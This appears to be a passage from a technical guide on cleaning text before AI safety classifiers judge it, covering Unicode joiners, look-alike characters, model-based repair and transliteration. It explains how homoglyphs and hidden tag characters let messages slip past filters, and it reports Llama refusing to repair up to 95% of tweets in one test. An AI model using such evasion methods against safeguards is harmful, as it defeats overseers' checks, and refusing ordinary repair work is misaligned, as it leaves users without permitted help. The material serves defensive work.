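Joiners are the difficult case when removing invisible characters. The zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ, U+200C) prevents two neighbouring characters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner (ZWJ, U+200D) signals that they should connect. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives an example from each of three languages.

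| Language | Code points with the joiner | Meaning | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC | "a letter" | "names of" |
| Malayalam | U+0D26 U+0D43 U+0D15 U+0D4D U+200C U+0D38 U+0D3E U+0D15 U+0D4D U+0D37 U+0D3F | "eyewitness" | An incorrect spelling |
| Sinhala | U+0DC1 U+0DCA U+200D U+0DBB U+0DD3 | The "Sri" of "Sri Lanka" | An unacceptable form of the same word |

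Persian uses the Arabic script, in which most letters connect to the next one. In the word for a letter that one posts, the ZWNJ stops the fourth letter from connecting to the fifth, which shows the reader where the noun ends and its suffix begins. Without the ZWNJ, the same six letters spell "names of". *Unicode Source Code Handling* gives a second example. The Persian word for "update" contains a ZWNJ, and deleting it leaves the man's name Behrooz. In both cases, context will usually show which word was meant.

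In Malayalam and Sinhala, a consonant has a built-in vowel, which a sign called a virama (U+0D4D in Malayalam, U+0DCA in Sinhala) cancels. Two consonants with a virama between them may then merge into one shape. The Malayalam word needs a ZWNJ to prevent the merger, and the Sinhala word needs a ZWJ to trigger it. Deleting either character misspells the word without turning it into a different one, and a classifier trained on correctly spelled text may handle the misspelling less well. In the Sinhala case, the Unicode Consortium also tried removing the space between "Sri" and "Lanka" and found the result still legible, so the invisible character matters more to how the name looks than the space does.

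Blanket bans on invisible characters have already caused trouble for users. Sinhala Wikipedia refused to register people whose names need a ZWJ, according to rathne's bug report *Cannot create a username containing a Zero width joiner*, which gives two such names. The software's maintainers list the bug as open and low priority.

### Emoji and regional flags

Emoji also use the ZWJ. The rainbow flag consists of a white flag, a variation selector that requests the emoji style, a ZWJ and a rainbow (U+1F3F3 U+FE0F U+200D U+1F308). If a filter deletes the invisible characters, the reader sees a white flag next to a rainbow. The programmer emoji, a woman and a laptop joined by a ZWJ, also splits into its two parts. A classifier can often guess the meaning from the parts, but it may misread the white flag as a sign of surrender.

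The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag (U+1F3F4) followed by invisible tag characters. The tags spell "gbeng" for England, "gbsct" for Scotland and "gbwls" for Wales, and a closing tag ends the sequence. A filter that deletes the tags turns all three into the same black flag.

Tags still need some control because Unicode has one for every printable ASCII character, so a series of tags can spell out a sentence that most software doesn't display. A filter can keep only the tag sequences that follow a black flag and match one of the three regional codes, and delete or report the rest. The Unicode Consortium's earlier advice on emoji in identifiers took the same approach. A paragraph that editors struck from its draft standard, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), allowed joiners, the emoji selector and tags only in the sequences that the emoji standard defines.

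### Rules that permit joiners in context

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39) offers an alternative to removing all joiners from words. It lists the contexts in which a joiner normally makes a visible difference and permits joiners only there.

| Rule | Character | Permitted position |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | ZWNJ | Between two letters that would otherwise connect in a cursive script |
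| A2 | ZWNJ | After a letter and a virama, and before another letter |
| B | ZWJ | After a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign comes next |

Each rule is a short search pattern built from properties that Unicode assigns to every character, so an engineer doesn't need to know the languages. The patterns also allow certain combining marks. The characters around the joiner must belong to a single script and be in NFC. The Unicode Consortium intends the rules to allow joiners where normal text requires them, exclude as many invisible differences as possible, and be simple enough for standard pattern-matching tools. Joiners are rare in most text, so the patterns seldom run.

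The Persian word for "update" shows how rule A1 works. It consists of the letters beh, heh, reh, waw and zain, with a ZWNJ after heh. Heh connects to a following letter and reh connects to a preceding one, so the rule permits the ZWNJ. In the Unicode Consortium's example, a programmer accidentally types another ZWNJ between waw and zain. Waw never connects to the letter after it, so this ZWNJ doesn't change how the word looks, and the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects a ZWNJ between the first two letters of "Version", because Latin letters don't connect this way.

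The patterns have changed over time. A 2018 proposal to the Unicode Consortium amended rules A2 and B because they rejected words with a nukta, a dot that some Indian scripts add to consonants. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) allowed marks between the ZWNJ and the next letter in rule A1, but the 2026 version doesn't. A deployer who copies the patterns from an old library may therefore get rules that are too strict for Hindi or looser than the current ones for Persian.

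Leroy and Davis argue that the advice to allow joiners only with context checks encouraged developers to exclude joiners altogether. The designers of Rust and Python did so, but they allowed 256 variation selectors that are invisible in almost all contexts. As a result, Persian programmers lost characters they needed, and the languages still accepted names with invisible differences. A safeguard team that finds the rules too much work and deletes only the well-known zero-width characters would likewise remove characters some users need and leave other invisible characters in place.

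### From identifiers to running text

The Consortium wrote these rules for usernames, web addresses and variable names. A website can reject a name that breaks a rule and ask the user for another, but a safeguard has to assess every message it receives. The natural adaptation is to delete the joiners that break the rules and keep the others. Because the single-script condition applies only to the characters around each joiner, it also works in a message that mixes Persian and English.

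Deployers can adopt the adapted rules without losing any coverage in English, because the rules don't permit joiners anywhere in a Latin-script word. They remove a ZWNJ inserted into "Paris", for example, just as blanket removal would, even though they allow the character in Persian.

In Persian, the six letters of the word for "names of" connect in three places, and rule A1 permits a ZWNJ in each, so the rule accepts 2³ = 8 versions of the string. Three are ordinary spellings. One means "a letter", and the other two mean "names of", which some writers spell with a ZWNJ before the plural ending and others without. The other five have odd gaps, but a Persian reader can probably still make them out. Blanket removal turns all eight into one string, which covers every variation but merges two words with different meanings. The context rules keep the words apart but leave eight versions for the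 classifier to handle, so they need support from training or from a Persian spelling tool.

The problem is worse for Tamil. The Unicode Consortium warns that Tamil needs a joiner in only one sequence, but the rules permit joiners in many others, where they are usually invisible. It suggests that implementers who know a script write tighter rules for it. For Tamil, that would mean permitting a joiner in that one sequence and deleting joiners everywhere else.

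The rules are also too strict for some running text. They cover what the Consortium calls modern customary usage, such as newspapers and street signs, but not teaching materials or religious texts, which people also send to assistants. A Hindi teacher may use a ZWJ to show half of a consonant on its own, and Persian writers put a ZWJ after the letter heh when they abbreviate the name of their calendar. Rule B permits a ZWJ only after a virama, so a filter that applies it would delete the ZWJ in the Persian abbreviation. The filter would also delete the ZWJs in emoji, so it needs the list of emoji sequences as an additional exception.

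The rules don't cover other invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, and some writers use the zero-width space to mark where a line may break. Deleting it doesn't change the letters, but it removes word boundaries that might have helped the tokenizer. A deployer with many Khmer users could keep the zero-width space between Khmer letters and delete it elsewhere, following the logic of rule A1.

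On balance, the context rules are the better default for text that a multilingual classifier will judge. Their errors mostly leave extra spellings in the text, and training can reduce the effect of these, whereas blanket removal deletes information that the classifier can't recover. Blanket removal is better for a keyword list, because the program only has to test whether two strings match and can delete every default-ignorable character from both before comparing them. A deployer can check the choice by running the rules on a sample of logged messages in each language and asking readers of that language to review what the filter deleted.

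Whichever rule the deployer picks, the filter has to normalize again after deleting any characters. Suppose a message contains an e, a zero-width space and a combining acute accent (U+0065 U+200B U+0301). NFC doesn't change this sequence because the zero-width space separates the letter from its accent. Deleting the space leaves U+0065 U+0301, which is not in NFC, and a second NFC pass is needed to turn it into é (U+00E9). A filter that skips the second pass fails the idempotence test, because running it again changes its output.

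## Look-alike characters: lookup tables and trained repair

A deployer needs a separate table to replace the look-alike characters that Unicode normalization leaves unchanged. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, confusables.txt, with Unicode Technical Standard 39. Each line pairs a character with its prototype, the character or short sequence that represents its look-alike group. For example, the prototype of Cyrillic с (U+0441) is the Latin c, and the prototype of the ligature œ is the two letters "oe". A character without a line is its own prototype.

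### Computing a skeleton

Version 18 of the standard, from August 2026, computes the skeleton of a string in four steps.

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete every default-ignorable character.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, because prototypes can bring in marks that need sorting.

The table shows these steps applied to "paypal" in Latin letters, the same word with two Cyrillic letters, and an ordinary written dose of medicine.

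| Step | Latin "paypal" | Mixed "pаypаl" | "10 mg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 U+0070 U+0061 U+006C | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 U+0070 U+0430 U+006C | U+0031 U+0030 U+0020 U+006D U+0067 |
| NFD | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Prototypes | paypal | paypal | lO rng |
| NFD | paypal | paypal | lO rng |

The Consortium calls two strings confusable if they have the same skeleton. The two spellings of "paypal" have the same skeleton, so a website can refuse to register the mixed one. A keyword filter can make the same comparison if it computes skeletons for both its keywords and the message.

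For strings with Hebrew or Arabic letters, the software must first put the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two strings stored in different orders can look identical in a left-to-right paragraph and different in a right-to-left one, so the software also needs the paragraph's direction as input.

### Why a classifier should not receive skeletons

In "10 mg", the digit 1 becomes a small l, the 0 becomes a capital O, and the m becomes the two letters "rn". The Consortium's worked example maps 1 to l, and paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* describes the other two changes. All three make sense for comparing appearances, since "rn" and "m" are hard to tell apart in many fonts. But a classifier that received "lO rng" would lose both the number and the unit.

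Skeletons also misspell ordinary English. Every m becomes rn, so "Can you recommend a hotel?" turns into "Can you recornrnend a hotel?" Different words can also end up with the same skeleton. Both "modem" and "modern" become "rnodern", and the Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop". The reordering step reverses the letters in Hebrew words.

The skeleton still meets both conditions for a canonicalizer, because it looks like the original string and all strings in the same group produce the same skeleton. But it is unsuitable for a classifier because it groups texts by appearance, regardless of meaning. The Consortium compares the skeleton to a hashcode, a value that programs compute only to compare data. It also says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", and a message to an assistant contains far more meaning than an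 identifier.

A deployer can still rewrite text with most of the table by leaving out the lines that change ASCII characters. disarm, an open-source library for cleaning text, takes this approach. It turns "рroduсt", which has a Cyrillic first letter and a Cyrillic с, into "product". According to disarm's *Threat Model* page, its Unicode functions leave ASCII text unchanged, so "10 mg" and "modem" stay the same. The trimmed table no longer covers substitutions within ASCII, such as a zero typed for the letter O, so the classifier has to handle those itself.

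The full table remains useful for short keyword lists, though it produces some false matches. paultendo reports that the chat server Ergo, which uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, drops the mapping from m to "rn" for this reason.

### Chains, versions and innocent words

Looking alike is not transitive, just as being one letter apart is not, but the Consortium treats it as transitive. Its contributors collected pairs of characters that look the same in common fonts, removed those that readers could always tell apart at normal sizes, and then grouped all characters connected by a chain of the remaining pairs. For instance, a Coptic letter maps to the Latin c because it resembles a Greek letter that resembles c.

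The Consortium acknowledges that the resulting test sometimes matches characters it should keep apart. An acute accent replaces the dot on an i, making it look the same as an accented dotless ı, so the table treats the two letters as equivalent everywhere. In Turkish they are separate letters, and "kır" (countryside) gets the same skeleton as "kir" (dirt). A graded measure of visual similarity would avoid such errors, but the Consortium chose the simpler method because a graded one needs much more computation and better data.

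Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode, because a character may map to a different prototype in the new table. A deployer who stores the skeletons of a blocklist therefore has to recompute them after every update. If the deployer rewrites text with the table, an update can also change the text that an unchanged classifier receives, which is a good reason to repeat the safety tests each time. Tables from before version 7.0 had a worse defect. Because of production errors, applying the mappings twice could give a different result from applying them once.

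The Consortium also warns that flagging every word with a complete look-alike in another script would flag many legitimate strings, because the table has so many links between Latin and Cyrillic. For example, "scope" and "circle" both have look-alikes made entirely of Cyrillic letters.

The Consortium also suggests checking where the word appears. A browser might warn the user if the Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" appeared before .com, where the Latin word belongs, but not if it appeared before the Cyrillic ending .рф. Chat messages have no such endings, but the surrounding words can serve the same purpose. A single Cyrillic word deserves more attention in an English sentence than in a Russian one.

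### Where the table and NFKC disagree

Many decorative letters appear both in the look-alike table and in the NFKC rules, and the two sometimes convert the same character differently. paultendo found 31 such conflicts in the Unicode 16 data: the old long s, 16 styled forms of the capital I, and seven styled forms each of the digits 0 and 1.

| Character | Prototype in the table | Result of NFKC |
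|---|---|---|
| ſ, the long s of old printed books | f | s |
| 𝐈, a bold mathematical capital I | l | I |
| 𝟎, a bold mathematical zero | O | 0 |
| 𝟏, a bold mathematical one | l | 1 |

Both columns are correct for their purposes, because the lookup table records what a character looks like, while NFKC converts the character to the one it stands for.

The order of the steps therefore matters. Applying NFKC to "teſt" before the table gives "test", but applying the table first gives "teft", which NFKC can't repair. With the full table, the long s is the only one of the 31 characters affected by the order. The full table also maps the plain I, 0 and 1, so their styled versions become l, O and l either way. With a table that leaves ASCII unchanged, the order matters for all 31. For example, if the 1 in "account10" is a mathematical digit, running NFKC first gives a readable "account10", while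 running the table first replaces the digit with a letter l.

The sensible order for rewriting text is therefore NFKC, then the trimmed table, then NFC, which is also the order in disarm's general security function. A deployer who avoids NFKC because of its effect on numbers can correct the 31 lines by hand instead. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-generated text, applies its table first, but that table is curated and covers stylised letters, so its developers could choose the targets themselves.

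Software should use NFD when comparing skeletons, as the standard specifies. paultendo examined existing look-alike detectors, including Chrome's check on domain names and the Rust compiler's warnings about variable names, and found none that ran NFKC before the lookup. Ergo also computes the skeleton before it converts capitals to small letters. A capital I looks like an l, but a small i doesn't, so converting first would hide the resemblance.

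### How many look-alikes the table covers

The table has about 6,565 entries. According to disarm's maintainers, 1,314 of these map a single character to a single Latin letter, and these matter most for English text. NFKC already handles many of them. paultendo counted about 1,400 characters that map to a Latin letter or digit and found that only 605 were still needed after NFKC.

Nobody knows how many look-alikes the table misses. Deng, Linsky and Wright (2020), in *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning*, estimated the number with a neural network that compares images of characters. They had no complete list of look-alikes to train on, but two characters picked at random almost never look alike. So they trained the network to give similar vectors to different pictures of the same character, and dissimilar vectors to pictures of different characters. They then compared all 116,294 characters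 their fonts could draw and counted any two as look-alikes if their vectors had a similarity above 0.93.

This produced 8,452 look-alikes that the Consortium had not recorded. The number depends heavily on the threshold, which Deng and colleagues call arbitrary. On a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, the network classified about 90% correctly. But 116,294 characters form about 6.8 billion pairs, nearly all of them non-matching, so even a very low error rate would add many false matches. Deng and colleagues inspected a sample and judged many of the matches genuine and some false. They also questioned whether people who read the scripts would confuse the characters.

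Later comparisons also suggest that the table is far from complete. disarm's maintainers checked about 4,859 letters from the list that Deng and colleagues released and found only about 11% of them in the Consortium's table. paultendo reports a further set, found by comparing fonts, in *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*. Nearly half of the 793 resemble l, i or j, because a single vertical stroke is a common shape.

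A table can also fail on look-alikes that involve more than one character. The Consortium gives the example of the Tamil word "shri", which people can write with either of two first letters. The two spellings look identical on some common platforms. The Consortium's data pairs a single character with another character or a sequence, so it can't record a match between two sequences. The Consortium adds that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention.

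The number of missing characters is a poor guide to how many altered messages a table would fail to repair, since people may reuse a small set of look-alikes. Some evidence suggests that the set grows, however. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) examined a collection of offensive tweets and found that new look-alikes appeared in the collection every year from 2009 to 2022.

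### A benchmark of cleaning tools

disarm's maintainers report a large comparison of cleaning tools, "Fire Extinguishers Full of Gasoline", in translit's *Adversarial-Text Defense*, a page from when the library was called translit. It covers eight preprocessing tools, two implementations of the Consortium's table and seven Unicode normalization baselines. The benchmark applied six kinds of alteration to texts from three classification tasks (sentiment, toxicity and news topics) and tested two small language models, for a total of 435,864 observations.

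The main measure is exact match recovery. If C is the alteration and P is the cleaning tool, then

exact match recovery = the share of texts t for which P(C(t)) = P(t).

A score of 1 means that cleaning the altered text always gives the same string as cleaning the original. The library scored 1.000 on hand-picked pairs of Latin letters and their Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Tools that map characters by sound scored about 0.49, because they turn the Cyrillic р into r instead of the p it resembles. Plain Unicode normalization gave no protection against look-alikes.

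The maintainers have since published results for a much broader sample, the 1,314 characters in the table that resolve to one Latin letter.

| Method | Exact match recovery, broad sample |
|---|---|
| NFKC | 0.103 |
| Tools that map by sound | 0.187 at most |
| disarm, look-alike function | 0.634 |
| disarm, full pipeline | 0.682 |
| Skeletons from the Consortium's table | 1.000 |

The drop from 1.000 to between 0.63 and 0.68 is large, even though the maintainers say the library neutralizes about 95% of the characters in the sample. The measure requires the whole text to match exactly, so a text with even one unrepaired character fails. If each altered character had an independent 95% chance of repair, a text with eight of them would be fully repaired only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

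The perfect score for skeletons should be treated with even more caution. The benchmark drew its alterations from the same table that the skeletons use, so it could not test look-alikes missing from that table. Exact match recovery also ignores damage to clean text, because it normalizes both the original and the altered text before comparing them. The function that replaces every message with "Paris" would score 1.000. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, the measure tests stability but not fidelity, and a deployer needs to test both.

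A pipeline that kept capital letters fully restored the classifiers' accuracy, while one that converted everything to lowercase reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on case-sensitive models. Unidecode, a popular tool for converting text to ASCII, made results worse on texts with invisible characters because it replaced them with visible ones. The tool ftfy was statistically equivalent to doing nothing, which isn't surprising because it is designed to repair encoding errors. People who maintain one of the competing tools reported all these figures, including those less flattering to it.

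### Restoring text from context

People can read "yоur vidео" despite the few strange letters because they know which words fit, without consulting a table. A trained model can do the same, even with a character it hasn't seen before, if the rest of the sentence makes the word clear.

Researchers tested normalizers against human attackers before they used large language models for repair. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) evaluated a normalizer on automatically altered text and on 98 hate speech samples from a security team. The team first wrote alterations from their own experience, then tried to get past the normalizer. Many of their changes resembled the automatic ones, but they also repeated letters, which shows that a fixed list of alterations can miss some that people easily think of.

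*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared lookup tables and trained models on text from real attacks. The researchers collected 262,258 emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud, extracted 26,591 English sentences with altered characters, and restored them by hand to get the correct answers. They automatically altered another 298,989 sentences from the same emails, so more than nine tenths of the combined set is synthetic.

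Lee and colleagues then tried five ways of restoring the text. For the lookup table, they used SimChar, an automatically built database of look-alikes, instead of the Consortium's database. They trained Character BERT, a small language model that processes text letter by letter, on 60% of the sentences. The results table shows the share of words that each method got right.

| Method | Real altered sentences | Real and synthetic combined |
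|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| Character recognition from images | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spelling corrector | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with a prompt | 71.7% | 52.0% |
| Character BERT | 99.8% | 95.7% |

The lookup table did worst on the real sentences and almost as badly as character recognition on the combined set. Its figures include unaltered words, so its success on altered words alone was probably even lower. disarm's *Threat Model* cites the 35% figure as a result on real phishing text, but the table got 55% of the words right in the real sentences.

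Character BERT's advantage comes partly from its training data. It was trained on other sentences from the same collection, and fraudsters reuse their wording, so the test probably contained many phrases that were also in the training data. The lookup table did not benefit from this overlap. A deployer whose users write about a wide range of subjects would probably see a smaller gap between the two methods.

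GPT-4o mini's result, however, probably understates its ability. The measure compares words by position, so one missing word can make every later word count as wrong. Lee and colleagues also measured how many words the restored and correct sentences share regardless of position. By that measure, GPT-4o mini scored 0.90 on the real sentences, ahead of the spelling corrector at 0.87 and the lookup table at 0.66.

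### What repair does for a classifier

Cooper and colleagues tested whether repair helps a classifier detect hate speech. They had two general-purpose models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, repair tweets in two ways. In direct repair, the model replaces the look-alikes in the altered tweet. In indirect repair, a program first replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model fills in the blanks. The prompts included up to ten examples.

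They first altered 28,746 ordinary tweets using patterns from real altered tweets, then measured how similar the repaired versions were to the originals, with identical texts scoring 1. Unrepaired tweets scored 0.64. Direct repair by GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 0.96, while Unicode normalization with NFC left it at 0.64 and with NFKD lowered it to 0.62.

The more important test used 700 real tweets containing look-alikes, and people had restored these tweets by hand for comparison. Four existing hate speech classifiers labeled each version without further training. The last column below shows their average F1 score.

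| Version of the tweets | Similarity to restoration by hand | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama, direct | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Restored by hand | 1 | 0.66 |

Direct repair by GPT-4o-mini recovered nearly all the lost performance. One classifier missed 84% of the altered hateful tweets, compared with 25% after this repair and 22% after restoration by hand. No classifier scored above 0.52 with any of the four standard tools that Cooper and colleagues tried, which included NFC and NFKD.

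Direct repair probably works better because the model can use the shape of the altered character. Indirect repair replaces that character with an underscore, which removes the information. In "You can no_ take aspirin", both "now" and "not" fit, and the two sentences give opposite advice. If the sentence had a look-alike of t instead of the underscore, a lookup table could recover "not", and so could a model that has learned which letter the character resembles. Some tweets also contained words written entirely in look-alikes, and indirect repair replaces every character in those words with an underscore.

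Both methods assume that the text should be in Latin letters. Indirect repair would delete nearly every letter of a Russian message before the model received it.

### Wrong repairs

A lookup table leaves any character it lacks in place, and the classifier can still treat that character as unusual. A repair model can instead produce a fluent sentence that the user never wrote. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a fraudster claims to have "started tracking your internet activities". GPT-4o mini restored this as "started taking about internet activities", which no longer mentions surveillance. It changed another sentence, about deleting everything the fraudster had on the victim, into a vague promise to let the victim know something.

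Other methods make different mistakes. The spelling corrector changed "everything i've got about you" into "everything love got about you" and returned no word for "internet activities". Character BERT tended to make errors in words with several altered letters in a row, where it had less context.

General-purpose models can also make changes that nobody requested. Cooper and colleagues found that both models censored swear words during direct repair. In one case, Llama replaced most of a word with asterisks when only one letter needed repair. Hate speech classifiers often rely on such words, so censoring them can make hate speech harder to detect. After indirect repair of a sample of 200 tweets, 15 of GPT-4o-mini's repairs and 20 of Llama's still contained underscores, mostly in hashtags, where people use them as spaces.

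A deployer can prevent many of these errors with a program that compares the repaired text with the original and rejects any change to an ordinary letter. This check would have rejected both the asterisks and the rewritten threats. The table can also list the letters that each strange character resembles, so that the model only has to pick the one that fits. If a character is missing from the table, the model has to rely on context alone.

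### Delay and failure

A lookup table needs one quick search per character, so it adds almost no delay. A generative repair model must rewrite the entire message before the classifier can start, and the delay grows with the message's length. Character BERT is a compromise that makes a prediction for each character instead of generating new text, which should make it faster than a generative model and leaves less room for invented wording.

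The repair model can also refuse to repair a message. While choosing their prompts, Cooper and colleagues tried 40 sets of examples for each method. Llama refused more than 10% of the tweets with 12 of the sets for indirect repair and 8 of the sets for direct repair. With the worst set, it refused 95.1%. The refusals were usually linked to examples that contained offensive language, which is hard to avoid when the task is to repair offensive tweets. GPT-4o-mini never refused in these tests. A system that lets messages through when repair fails would be least reliable on harmful messages, because they are the most likely to trigger a refusal. When repair fails, the classifier should judge the original text instead.

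Large models may not need the repair step. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo tested four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two contracts and a set of hospital discharge instructions written with look-alikes. The look-alikes did not fool the models, but processing the altered text could cost five times as much, because look-alikes break words into many more tokens. Repair is therefore most useful in front of a small classifier, while a lookup table in front of a large model mainly saves money.

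A deployer can keep the average delay low by sending only suspicious messages to the repair model. The Consortium's test for mixed scripts can find them with little computation. It lists the scripts in which each character occurs and checks whether all the characters in a string share at least one. "Circle" passes if all its letters are Latin but fails if some are Cyrillic. Normal Japanese writing mixes several scripts, so the test counts that combination as one writing system.

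The test works better on single words than on whole messages, since many people put an English name in a Russian sentence. It misses words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, and it misses "Circ1e" because digits belong to every script. It also flags some harmless words, such as the brand name "Toys-Я-Us" and scanning errors in Uzbek text. But a false alarm only sends the message for repair, which takes a little time and carries little risk for the rest of the text if the repair can change only the strange characters.

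## Transliteration and unequal costs across languages

A look-alike table maps characters by appearance. Many text-cleaning tools transliterate instead, converting text from one script to another, usually by sound. The Cyrillic letter р looks like a Latin p but sounds like r, so a look-alike table replaces it with p and a transliteration table replaces it with r.

### Sound and appearance

The table applies both kinds of mapping to three texts.

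| Text | Mapped by appearance | Mapped by sound |
|---|---|---|
| "рroduсt", English with a Cyrillic р and с | product | rrodust |
| роса, Serbian for "dew" | poca | rosa |
| Москва, Russian for "Moscow" | mocĸвa | Moskva |

Someone who puts a Cyrillic р into an English word chooses it because it looks like a Latin p, so a tool that maps letters by sound replaces one misspelling with another, as in disarm's benchmark. But a Serbian who writes роса means the sounds, which are written "rosa" in Latin letters. The outputs for Москва come from translit's documentation, which gives "mocĸвa" as an example of using the wrong pipeline on legitimate text.

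Transliteration helps match different spellings of the same word. A program that keeps only ASCII characters deletes the Russian greeting "Привет мир" entirely, but one that transliterates it produces "Privet mir", which a search can still find. Similarly, a keyword filter can transliterate both its list and the message before comparing them. How well this works depends on how closely the two ways of writing correspond, which varies enormously between languages.

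### Serbian, Nepali and Chinese

Serbian is close to the ideal case. Each of its 30 Cyrillic letters has one Latin counterpart, so a short table converts Cyrillic to Latin without guessing. Three of the counterparts are the letter pairs dž, lj and nj. Gorman and Pinter (2024) note in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* that writers think of each pair as a single letter, and that Unicode has single code points for them, which NFKC splits in two. The pairs make the reverse conversion slightly harder. "Nj" usually stands for њ, but in "injekcija" (injection) it stands for two separate Cyrillic letters, so a program needs a list of exceptions.

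Even Serbian text requires a Serbian transliteration table, because Serbians write ж as ž, while a standard table for Russian converts it to "zh". Many people also leave out the diacritics when they type quickly, which turns "šuma" (forest) into "suma" (sum).

Nepali has no standard Latin spelling. On social media, people often type it in Latin letters, mixed with English, and spell words roughly as they sound. For *LipiMix*, Sapkota, Giri and colleagues (2026) collected 92,762 spellings of 15,651 words from online comments, about six per word. The word for "it will happen" appears as "huncha", "hunchha", "hunxa" and "hunachha", among others.

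A rule could merge these spellings by ignoring most vowels. Sapkota and colleagues used a code of this kind, which reduces "huncha", "hunchha" and "hunachha" to HNCA. But it also gives "bal" and "bol" the same code, so people had to check the groups by hand. Some spellings are ambiguous even before a rule is applied. "Bal" can mean strength or hair, and "kala" can mean art or black, and only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning the writer intended.

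Sapkota and colleagues therefore trained a model to convert whole sentences into Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali. Before the model runs, a program applies some spelling rules and replaces known variants with a standard form. On 500 social media comments, the system had a word error rate of 21.9%, compared with 60.9% for Google's transliteration tool. Some of these errors are minor, such as a missing nasal sign, and ten native speakers gave the output an average accuracy rating of 4.6 out of 5. Still, a classifier that received this system's output would be reading text with roughly one word in five written incorrectly. The model also converts English words such as "extra" into Devanagari, and restoring them takes a further step.

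People who type Arabic in Latin letters, a practice called Arabizi, often use digits for sounds that English lacks, such as 3 and 7 for two throat consonants. A rule that replaces 3 with E to undo obfuscation would corrupt these words. There is less evidence on how well models handle Arabizi. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tests how well models write romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, but does not cover Arabizi.

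Chinese loses the most in transliteration. Pinyin, the standard romanization, marks the tone of each syllable, but people usually type it without tones. "Mai" can then mean 买 (buy) or 卖 (sell), a difference that matters for a safeguard when the object is a medicine or a weapon. Tone marks would distinguish these, but not 巴黎 (Paris) and 巴厘 (Bali), which are both "Bālí". Automatic romanization also adds errors. The maintainers of disarm describe their conversion of Chinese, Arabic and Indic scripts as "fundamentally lossy" because it handles one character at a time and ignores context.

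### What a classifier loses when it learns from romanized text

Collisions between words matter less if the surrounding text resolves them. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) measured the remaining loss by training language models from scratch on the same documents written in the native script, in Latin letters with diacritics (marks such as accents), or in plain Latin letters. They then trained each model on five tasks, including topic classification and finding names.

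| Language | Native script | Latin letters with diacritics | Plain Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 76.3 | 74.1 |

Average scores for Arabic, Hindi and Russian hardly changed after romanization. Vietnamese, which already uses Latin letters, also showed no notable drop without its tone marks. Chinese scores fell by 4.3 points when romanized without diacritics and by 2.1 points with them, and Japanese scores also declined. The losses were concentrated in tasks that label individual words. On tasks that label a whole text, as a safeguard does, romanized models scored nearly as well as native-script models. Ebing and colleagues attribute this to the context in longer texts.

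These results are encouraging, but they may not hold in deployment. The models were trained only on romanized text, produced by a program that always spells a word the same way. A deployer who romanizes messages for an existing classifier gives it text unlike most of its training data. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, romanizing the questions cut accuracy by more than half in Chinese and Farsi.

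Larger models may not need transliterated input. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration, describes evidence that models trained mainly on English often represent words from other scripts in Latin letters in their middle layers, before producing output in the original script. translit's maintainers advise against romanizing prompts for a multilingual model, because the model handles the native script better than any romanization.

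### Lost vowel signs and tone marks

Some normalizers damage text without changing its script. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, came with a program that standardizes transcripts before they are scored for errors. For languages other than English, it applies NFKC and then replaces every character in Unicode's "mark" category with a space. In *What is lost in Normalization?*, Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) tested what this does to the sentence "This is an example."

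| Language | Before | After | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Tämä on esimerkki. | tämä on esimerkki | 0.95 |
| Hindi | यह एक उदाहरण है । | यह एक उद हरण ह | 0.38 |
| Tamil | இது ஒரு உதாரணம். | இத ஒர உத ரணம | 0.00 |

Finnish keeps its dots because NFKC first combines each one with its letter into a single code point. Hindi and Tamil lose their vowel signs because these remain separate marks. The Hindi word for "example" also breaks into two fragments. Thai and Malayalam scored 0.00 as well.

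For the same reason, the program would preserve tone marks in Vietnamese but remove some in Yoruba. Unicode has a single code point for every marked vowel in Vietnamese, so "má" would survive. The Yoruba ọ́ has no such code point and needs a separate accent, which the program would remove. The Yoruba words ọkọ́ (hoe) and ọkọ̀ (vehicle) would both become ọkọ (husband).

This damage made Whisper appear more accurate. Manohar and colleagues compared the word error rates of versions of Whisper adapted to each language, with and without the normalization. Normalization lowered the rate by 4.5 points in English and by 34.1 in Malayalam. The rate falls because breaking words into fragments increases the number of "words" in the correct transcript, and many of the fragments match. The evaluation normalizes both texts before comparing them, so it can't detect what both have lost. Exact match recovery,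 the measure in disarm's benchmark, has the same limitation.

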